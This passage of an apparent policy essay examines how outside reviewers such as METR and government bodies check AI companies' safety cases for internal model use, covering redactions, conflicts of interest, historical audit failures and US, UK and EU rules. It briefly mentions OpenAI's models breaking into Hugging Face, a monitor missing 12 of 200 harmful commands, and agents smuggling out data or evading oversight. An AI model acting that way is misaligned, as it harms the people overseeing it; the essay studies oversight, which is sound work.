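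The removed material might still have mattered to other readers. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called these judgments subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without any note. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The missing details might have been very important to a reader who wanted to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

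The assurance is also weaker when the conclusion is broad. If a reviewer concludes only that a risk is low, a company can remove many details before that conclusion loses its support. A more specific finding, such as that a monitor catches 94% of harmful commands but misses most attempts to alter training data, would depend on many more of the details.

A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and had published only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. It would have been accurate to say that the report had no important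 redactions, even though METR found the published argument inadequate.

A statement about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that the reviewer never received. METR told readers that Anthropic had dropped a check on computing power. A reviewer without the right to mention this could still have signed a truthful statement about redactions, without telling readers about the dropped check.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but would not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Cotra adds that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly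 from public documents, because competitors face legal and social difficulties in sharing details privately.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, falls well short of that standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

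### The danger of leaks

Companies have good reason to ask whether a reviewer can keep their secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, after a researcher's own cloud server was accidentally exposed to the internet. They used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models heavily, and because a developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

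The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the theft was mainly embarrassing. The incident in May could have been much worse. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems while METR had accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished test results. The database was meant to cover only non-sensitive models, but some data from sensitive ones had ended up in it.

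An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR and its security consultants believe nobody reached sensitive information, although the attackers had briefly probed the same route. METR has since separated its public services from its internal ones, hired a head of security and increased its monitoring. Before publishing its account, it showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes.

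METR already had strict rules about confidential information. According to METR (2026), it sorts information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model can see what the model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR warns them not to bet on prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge, or to confirm that they lack access to something, because people could then work out by elimination what they do have access to.

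These rules have drawbacks. If only a few people at METR can see the evidence, fewer of their colleagues can point out a mistake. Staff must also base their comments about AI companies on public information alone, and should avoid sweeping statements about what no company can yet do, so the people who know most about a company's internal models may be less free to discuss them than anyone else. This may partly explain why Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, could publicly draw a stronger conclusion from it than METR did.

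METR is also an unusually attractive target because it holds secrets from several competing developers, and one serious breach could expose them all. But the extra risk to any single company seems modest. Anthropic already promises to share its full Risk Report with at least 200 of its own employees, so six more readers add little risk. If embedded evaluators work on the company's hardware, the most sensitive files never have to be on METR's systems. The company might then see what its evaluators were searching for, so the agreement should restrict who can look at records of their searches.

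### Who else could read the evidence

Anthropic has so far refused to show the full acceleration assessment to the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the missing material on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and was still assessing the trade-off.

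Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that a reason not to publish evidence is not automatically a reason to withhold it from a confidential reader. His criticism of Anthropic's motives is less convincing. If METR is correct about the pace of progress, helping every other developer go faster could be dangerous as well as bad for Anthropic's business. But the redactions the company defends on safety grounds also serve its commercial interest, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a particular cut.

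A committee would also need specialist advice to understand the measurements, and every copy of the assessment adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic could let members and their advisers read it in a secure room, without bringing phones or taking copies away. Giving a second group of evaluators the same access would be a better test of METR's judgment, because that group could challenge METR's interpretation of the evidence.

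Anthropic could also set an expiry date for each redaction. Details of a training method may be worth very little to rivals after a year, and other researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. By then, though, Anthropic's staff would probably have moved on to stronger models.

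## Conflicts of interest and rubber-stamping

Few outsiders can read the confidential evidence behind a safety case, so everyone else depends on those few being willing to give an unwelcome verdict. A reviewer has a conflict of interest if something other than the evidence gives them a reason to prefer one verdict. Rubber-stamping means approving a safety case routinely, without a real chance of rejecting it. Conflicts of interest often lead to rubber-stamping, but reviewers with nothing at stake can do it too, out of habit or because they have no time to read the safety case.

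### How a reviewer can be compromised

The most familiar problem is that a firm paid by the company it reviews may worry about losing next year's contract. It can please the client without lying. In the invented case of the overnight research runs, where the monitor missed 12 of 200 harmful commands, a paid reviewer could lead with the 94% detection rate and put the misses in an appendix.

A reviewer's fee usually stays the same whatever the reviewer concludes, but a reviewer who owns shares in the company may lose money by reporting that it should stop using its best model. A stake in a competitor creates the opposite incentive. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, a part-owner of the assessor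 could benefit from bad news about OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the stake is a reason for disclosure more than for suspicion. Two American heart associations sensibly allow an expert with a competing interest to join the discussion but not to vote on the affected recommendations.

Reviewers who take no money from a company still depend on it for future access. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the design of the exercise and its relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but a reviewer who needed nothing from the companies might have tried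 harder to check whether the claims were true.

Personal ties influence reviewers more subtly. It is unpleasant to tell a friend that their work endangers people, and easy to accept a friend's explanation for a strange test result. A reviewer may not notice that they asked a friend fewer questions than they would have asked a stranger.

Shared beliefs can bias even a reviewer with no ties to the developer. People who learned the same theories of how AI might go wrong will tend to miss the same dangers. Shared beliefs could also make a review either stricter or more lenient. A reviewer who fears an AI catastrophe may be a harsher judge than an ordinary auditor, but may also hesitate to slow down the most careful developer because they want it to stay ahead of its rivals.

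The company can also bias the verdict by choosing the reviewer. Suppose it knows five competent groups, and two of them sincerely think the monitor's twelve misses are acceptable. If it hires one of those two, it will get an honest approval that most experts would not have given. Checking the group for financial or personal ties to the company would not reveal this bias.

### Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers

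Anthropic's safety policy addresses most of these problems. The company promises to choose external reviewers who have significant experience testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Reviewers should also have incentives to be candid. For example, the policy rules out a team that relies "entirely" on repeat work from AI developers for its income and standing.

The policy bars the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in their chain of command from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It also bars the reviewers and those above them from having a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which it defines as a family relationship, a romantic relationship or a shared living arrangement.

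Including the reviewers' managers is sensible, because a manager can soften a report without having worked on it. But the criteria don't mention close friendships, recent employment at Anthropic or a pending job offer. The word "entirely" also excludes hardly anyone, since a team that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could still qualify.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. The trustees can reject a bad reviewer, but they may find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has proposed the most lenient of several good ones. The company describes external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

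In October 2026 Anthropic stated a stricter version of the test, under which its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier it had announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

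Accenture is far too large to depend on one client's fee, but the partner who runs the project may depend on it heavily. Accenture also helps its own clients adopt Claude under a partnership it announced with Anthropic in December 2025. Even if the firm met Anthropic's financial criterion, its staff would still have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

### METR's money, tokens and friends

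METR has less of a financial conflict of interest. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, including support through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI has also supported it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably still pay its staff if Anthropic stopped cooperating with it.

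METR has also become stricter about donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

The ban doesn't cover investors. METR has received money on the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation published by the AI Evaluator Forum, does not require evaluators to disclose whether their donors hold such stakes. An investor in Anthropic may want strict oversight of it, but readers should be able to take the investment into account.

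METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally sell access to their models by the token, a unit of text. These tokens are a valuable gift, as the theft of METR's credits in March showed. They don't make METR's staff richer, but METR uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer could slow down much of its work by withdrawing them. With its new funding, METR could reduce this dependence by paying the list price for public models and accepting free access only to models that aren't for sale.

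Personal ties are harder for outsiders to judge. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those companies' staff. Neither of these breaks Anthropic's rules, which prohibit only the three closest kinds of relationship. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports, but readers have to trust its account of these ties.

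Job offers are a more serious problem. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one evaluator in the autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The question on the AEF-1 checklist is only whether staff work for the company while evaluating it, so the recorded answer was "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but moving the evaluator to other work would have been better.

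Such cases will recur because METR needs people who could otherwise work for frontier developers, and Barnes has written that it competes with those developers for staff. Bak-Coleman also mentions that a METR contributor to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left that company. Banning everyone who has worked at a developer would exclude many of the people who understand the evidence. A cooling-off period of a year or two seems a better compromise. During that time, former employees could advise on a review of their old employer but not decide its verdict.

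METR and Anthropic share some beliefs and a social circle. METR says it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Anthropic's policy is one of these. METR therefore knows very well how such a policy should work, but it might be slow to conclude that the whole approach has failed.

By Anthropic's criteria, METR clearly has the expertise and seems to have no financial interest in the company. It also doesn't depend entirely on developers, because its donors pay its staff and it can study public models without anyone's permission. But its reviews of internal use require access that only developers can give.

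### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He named METR as an example and cited bank supervision as a precedent. A few days later, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) said plainly that it is not.

Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious objection. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw, and so would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standards, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

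The essay also questions METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving's main backers as investors in Anthropic. The funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

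Gyges suspects that the funder expected the RAND money to reach METR but admits having no proof. A more ordinary explanation is that METR and RAND had already worked together on a project that the Audacious Project funded in 2024. There is better evidence that many of the people who finance, review and run frontier AI safety work have known each other for years.

Another objection is that METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges quotes, and only some of them evaluated models. Anthropic employs thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company does, let alone check it.

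For decisions about internal use, METR's lack of authority is the most important problem, though Gyges ranks it last. A bank must give examiners its records and cannot dismiss them over findings it dislikes, and the agency they work for can order the bank to change its practices. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. Societies let some industries regulate themselves, as with age ratings for films and video games, but Gyges points out that those industries don't claim their products threaten human survival.

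### How well the objections hold up

METR's publications are the best evidence against the charge that it is captive. In May METR (2026) found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, and on 5 November, after Gyges's essay, it disputed the company's finding that its July models were below the early warning threshold. Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors five days later. A reviewer whose main aim was to please Anthropic would have waited or used vaguer language.

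These disagreements had relatively minor consequences for Anthropic because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. They don't show how METR would behave if its verdict threatened the company's most important internal project.

Gyges's standard for personal ties is reasonable, but accountants are a weaker example than the comparison suggests, because the company under audit normally pays them and few of them could judge whether a model can hide its reasoning. Among Anthropic's evaluators, the conventional professional firm has the more direct financial conflict. Accountants' skills are better suited to checking METR's conflicts, as Gyges suggests, than to reviewing the safety case.

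A small review team can still do useful work. Auditors in every field work from samples, and a handful of METR staff learned enough in the autumn to dispute Anthropic's public account of its threshold. A team that small can't watch thousands of employees and their agents every day, but it can test whether the company's own monitoring works, and that is probably the most it should promise.

Gyges also gives bank examiners too much credit. They don't imprison anyone themselves, and their legal powers haven't always kept them independent of the banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors were often too deferential. One person he interviewed saw the problem set in within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners who work inside a bank eat lunch with the same people every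 day, and so will METR's embedded staff.

The objection that METR lacks authority has no good answer. Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded team publishes, and expelling METR after a critical report would attract bad publicity. That gives METR some influence, but it cannot require Anthropic to show it a particular record or stop a particular use. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not intended to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

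Gyges is right that the comparison with bank examiners misleads. But the essay goes too far in calling it a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation, because it offers no evidence about Amodei's motives. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. METR looks like a competent critic with some independence, but a government would be mistaken to treat it as a substitute for a regulator.

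### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in India suggests that the terms of a reviewer's job may matter more than the reviewer's character. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the regulator changed those terms.

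Researchers studied 473 factories over two years and randomly placed about half of them under a new audit system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in this group and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

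Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

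Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only where the new terms applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

The result carries over only partly to AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a model has dangerous goals. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, whereas a random draw between METR and one or two other groups would not achieve much. And the audits went to a regulator with the power to punish factories, while no one with similar power is waiting for METR's reviews.

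Central payment would also change less for METR than for Accenture, because METR already takes no fee. The repeat checks seem easier to copy. A second team could rerun the trial of a company's monitor, recount the missed commands or read a random sample of the transcripts the first reviewers called harmless. Reviewers would then know that someone might compare their factual claims with the records, although such checks would not settle whether the model is safe.

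### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find dangers of this kind. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the safety case had failed.

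BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, did most of the analysis under contract to the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. On paper, the safety case had an expert author, a responsible customer and an outside check.

BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". For many of these, it recommended only further work. At a 2004 handover meeting, its representatives gave the customer the impression that the job was essentially complete. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior member without supervising him properly. The team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and wrongly classed the danger from the hot duct as tolerable.

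QinetiQ's staff supported BAE's work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach lax and compliant. QinetiQ had not written the safety case and did not work for BAE, so a check of its independence from the author would probably have found little wrong. But it advised the same ministry team that wanted the project finished, and nobody made sure that it had read the reports before signing.

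Haddon-Cave found that all of this stemmed from a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork and did not stop the process, because they did not seriously expect to find a reason to ground the aircraft. Each organisation could also assume that another had looked more carefully.

A company that has used AI agents internally for a year without a disaster could easily start to think the same way. It would have even less justification, because its next model may differ from the last far more than one Nimrod differed from another. The case also shows that adding reviewers can make things worse if each relies on the others.

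The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX went wrong although a regulator had the final say. The US Federal Aviation Administration authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee investigated. Its 2020 report described a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the delay catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees knew about the result, but the regulator did not. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. These employees had a public duty, but Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. A government that let AI developers' staff certify internal models on its behalf would create the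 same problem.

### Safeguards that these cases support

The Gujarat experiment supports taking the choice of reviewer away from the company. At Anthropic, the trust could choose from a list of qualified groups instead of approving the company's proposal. The shortage of experts makes a lottery impractical for now, but the trust could alternate between METR, Apollo Research and others, or give each section of a Risk Report to a different group without telling the groups in advance which section they would get. Appointing reviewers for several reports at a time, and letting the company end an appointment early only for a serious breach of confidentiality, would also reduce their fear of losing access.

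Every large developer could pay into a pool that funds the reviews, for instance in proportion to its spending on computing power. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records one evaluator's version of the rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". The same speaker was most confident that evaluators need an explicit policy, because without one they may drift towards taking money from the companies they audit, as financial auditors did. The pool could also buy tokens, so reviewers would not need them as gifts. Developers might still contribute less if they disliked the results, which is an argument for fixing contributions years ahead or making them compulsory.

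Reviewers' dissent should be recorded in writing. Anthropic already asks external reviewers to state where they disagree with a Risk Report and why, and lets them publish concerns about how it treated them during the review. It could also ask each reviewer to write down a verdict before the group discusses the case, so that a cautious majority cannot play down one person's objection. The Nimrod case suggests that the page everyone signs should also state how many hazards are unresolved and which documents each person has read. A list of documents read would have made it hard for QinetiQ's representative to complete the page without either opening a report or lying.

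Assigning a team to argue against the safety case would help counter the assumption that the system is safe anyway. The company would give this team the same evidence and time as everyone else and ask it for the strongest argument that the internal use is too dangerous. For the overnight research runs, the team would start with the twelve commands that the monitor missed and ask what a model could achieve using only commands like those. The decision-makers would then have to answer the team's argument in writing.

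Appointing someone to argue against the safety case can also become a ritual. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people told to play devil's advocate. Groups thought more originally when the dissent was sincere. The company should therefore appoint someone who already doubts its argument, perhaps one of the outside critics it finds most irritating. The executives who want to use the model should not decide whether that person is reappointed.

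Someone independent could also test reviewers by occasionally sending them a safety case with a few serious planted faults, such as a monitor trial run on the wrong version of the model, and counting how many they find. Developers test their monitors in much the same way. If a reviewer approved the faulty case, it would be hard to justify trusting their approval of a real one.

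## Review by government bodies

METR can review Anthropic's internal models only as long as Anthropic allows it. A legislature could give a public body a legal right of access, and the power to punish companies that mislead it and forbid uses it considers too dangerous. No government appears to have given one body all these powers over the internal use of AI models, though several have taken partial steps.

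### What a state can add

When Anthropic declined to show a House of Commons committee the full assessment of its research speed-up, the committee's chair could do little except ask again. A regulator with a statutory right to the document could have set a deadline and fined the company for missing it. In the invented case of the overnight research runs, such a regulator could collect the monitor's logs itself instead of relying on the trial of 200 commands that the company chose to report. It could also legally require the engineers to answer its questions truthfully, which would protect anyone worried about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

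Some of the knowledge relevant to reviewing safety cases is a state secret. METR (2025) told the US government in its *Response to Request for Information* that tests of whether a model can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would probably overlap heavily with classified information. The people who know most about such weapons work for government departments, and a company can't simply hire them and publish what they say. METR also suggested that the government test developers' security the way a hostile state would attack it, and share what its counterintelligence staff know. Hardly anyone outside government can judge whether a company is right to claim in its safety case that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the model.

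A company must also follow a regulator's order even if its executives disagree with it. Officials answer to voters, at least indirectly, so they have a better claim to accept risks on the public's behalf than a nonprofit or a self-appointing trust does.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within Britain's science and technology department, is the best-known government tester of frontier models. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In November 2026 the British government announced another £500 million, but according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), that money must also pay for cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

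UK AISI tests what models can do in areas such as hacking and autonomous research, whether their safeguards hold, and how reliably they behave as intended. It does this by invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it that power would require legislation.

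Its researchers have also worked on how to write safety cases. In 2024 they helped produce a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to enable serious cyberattacks. In January 2025, with Redwood Research, they sketched a safety case arguing that a hypothetical AI agent used inside an AI company would not smuggle out sensitive data. Few exercises come closer to a safety case for internal use, but the company was also hypothetical, so nobody had to decide whether to let the agent run.

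UK AISI does not appear to have published a review of a real developer's safety case like METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. It mostly publishes tests of models and their safeguards. It says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches and supports their safety decisions, so its staff may criticise developers' arguments in private. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens or whether developers heed the criticism.

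OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed that a voluntary tester can find problems but cannot make a company wait for it to check the fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a serious weakness in the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, then launched the model, although UK AISI had not been able to run the tests it needed to verify the final version. The finding probably made the product safer, but OpenAI alone decided whether the fix was good enough.

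It is unclear whether UK AISI gets access to models meant only for internal use. It describes its work as testing systems before and after launch, and doesn't mention systems that nobody plans to launch. Mythos Preview is the nearest known case. Transformer reported that when Anthropic limited the model to American organisations in April, it made an exception for UK AISI. So the institute can get access to a model that the public can't use. But Anthropic was already giving Mythos Preview to selected outsiders, and it has no plan to do that with Model 2.

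In September the institute lost some of its access for reasons unrelated to its work. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that the institute had missed a new Anthropic model. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Trump administration soon reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

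A British law could require developers to submit any model they sell in Britain, but British inspectors would struggle to examine one that never leaves a data centre in the United States. Google DeepMind is an exception because its headquarters are in London, where inspectors could visit. For the American companies, compulsory review of internal use would have to come mainly from American law.

On 30 November UK AISI published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also says that AI improving itself without human involvement has come a lot closer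 in recent months. That danger arises inside companies, before they release a model. In response, Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. He also proposed an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk, but he did not announce a power to inspect them.

British ministers still tend to talk about the release of AI systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, tells companies not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks. A company could follow that advice and still let its whole staff use the system. However, the government is considering how companies should report serious incidents and near misses, which could happen during internal use as easily as after release.

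### The American center and the June order

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does a similar job from a weaker position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress allotted the institute up to $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of what Britain spends. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give it access to major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not guarantee access to models that the companies kept for internal use. Like UK AISI, CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of a developer's whole safety argument.

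On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that gave federal agencies a larger role. According to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI's parent body, had 60 days to carry it out. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that they had to develop a classified way of measuring a model's hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable models. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

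The order ties government access to a model's release. A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but that period can't be set for a model that never leaves the company. Developers can also ask whether a model still under development is covered, so officials might learn about an internal model early, but only if the company chose to ask. The test for coverage concerns hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at automating AI research might not be covered.

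PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the arrangement with the mandatory one that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The two are similar, but the Biden-era rule suited internal use better because it required developers of the largest models to tell the government about training runs and safety test results, whether or not they planned to release the models.

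The agencies finished the new framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. An official review under secret rules may catch dangerous models, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers apply the same standard to every company.

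The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not have done so anyway, because the president would need an existing law that gives him the power or a new one from Congress.

### Export controls as a stop order

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could already force a model out of use. On 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic disabled both models that night. According to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access*, it cut off all its customers, including Americans, to comply.

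AlternativeTo reported that the restriction also covered foreign nationals working at Anthropic. The statement withdrawing the restriction, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, supports this. In it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

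For a short time, the US government decided by nationality who could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 internally. Under the public terms, an American engineer could have let the model run experiments unattended all night, while a French colleague could not have used it for even minor tasks. Nothing published suggests that officials had examined Anthropic's safety argument for internal use.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls within three weeks, after what Lutnick described as an evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. By then the government had influenced a second launch. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI went along with this but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

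In these episodes, officials got two models switched off in a day, which weakens the common assumption that governments are too slow to stop an AI company. But they published no standard or detailed reasons, so a developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have had trouble working out what to change.

### What the law requires for internal use

State and European laws deal with internal use more directly. In its guide to reporting on internal use, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy interprets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. The institute designed a single report format to satisfy all three, and suggests that developers confidentially send regulators most details about possible misuse by staff.

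California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The office has to protect the summaries and limit who can read them. The law doesn't require the office to judge whether an assessment is sound, and the office cannot forbid a use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework.

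For the overnight research runs, a Californian official would probably receive a one-paragraph summary in which the company says it assessed the risk and found it low. The twelve missed commands might not appear in it. The summary is still somewhat useful, because the company takes a legal risk if it lies, and investigators will have a dated record if something goes wrong later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts oversight in a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The office is also meant to publish annual reports on developers, which will require its staff to read and compare what developers submit. This is better than only requiring developers to file documents, but the office does not approve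 models in advance.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which the Californian law does not. An audit of procedure alone would show that the monitor ran every night, but not whether it was good enough. A yearly audit could also miss a model that staff used for four months and then replaced. Even a damning audit finding is not an order to stop using a model.

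Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice must submit something much closer to a safety case. They send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

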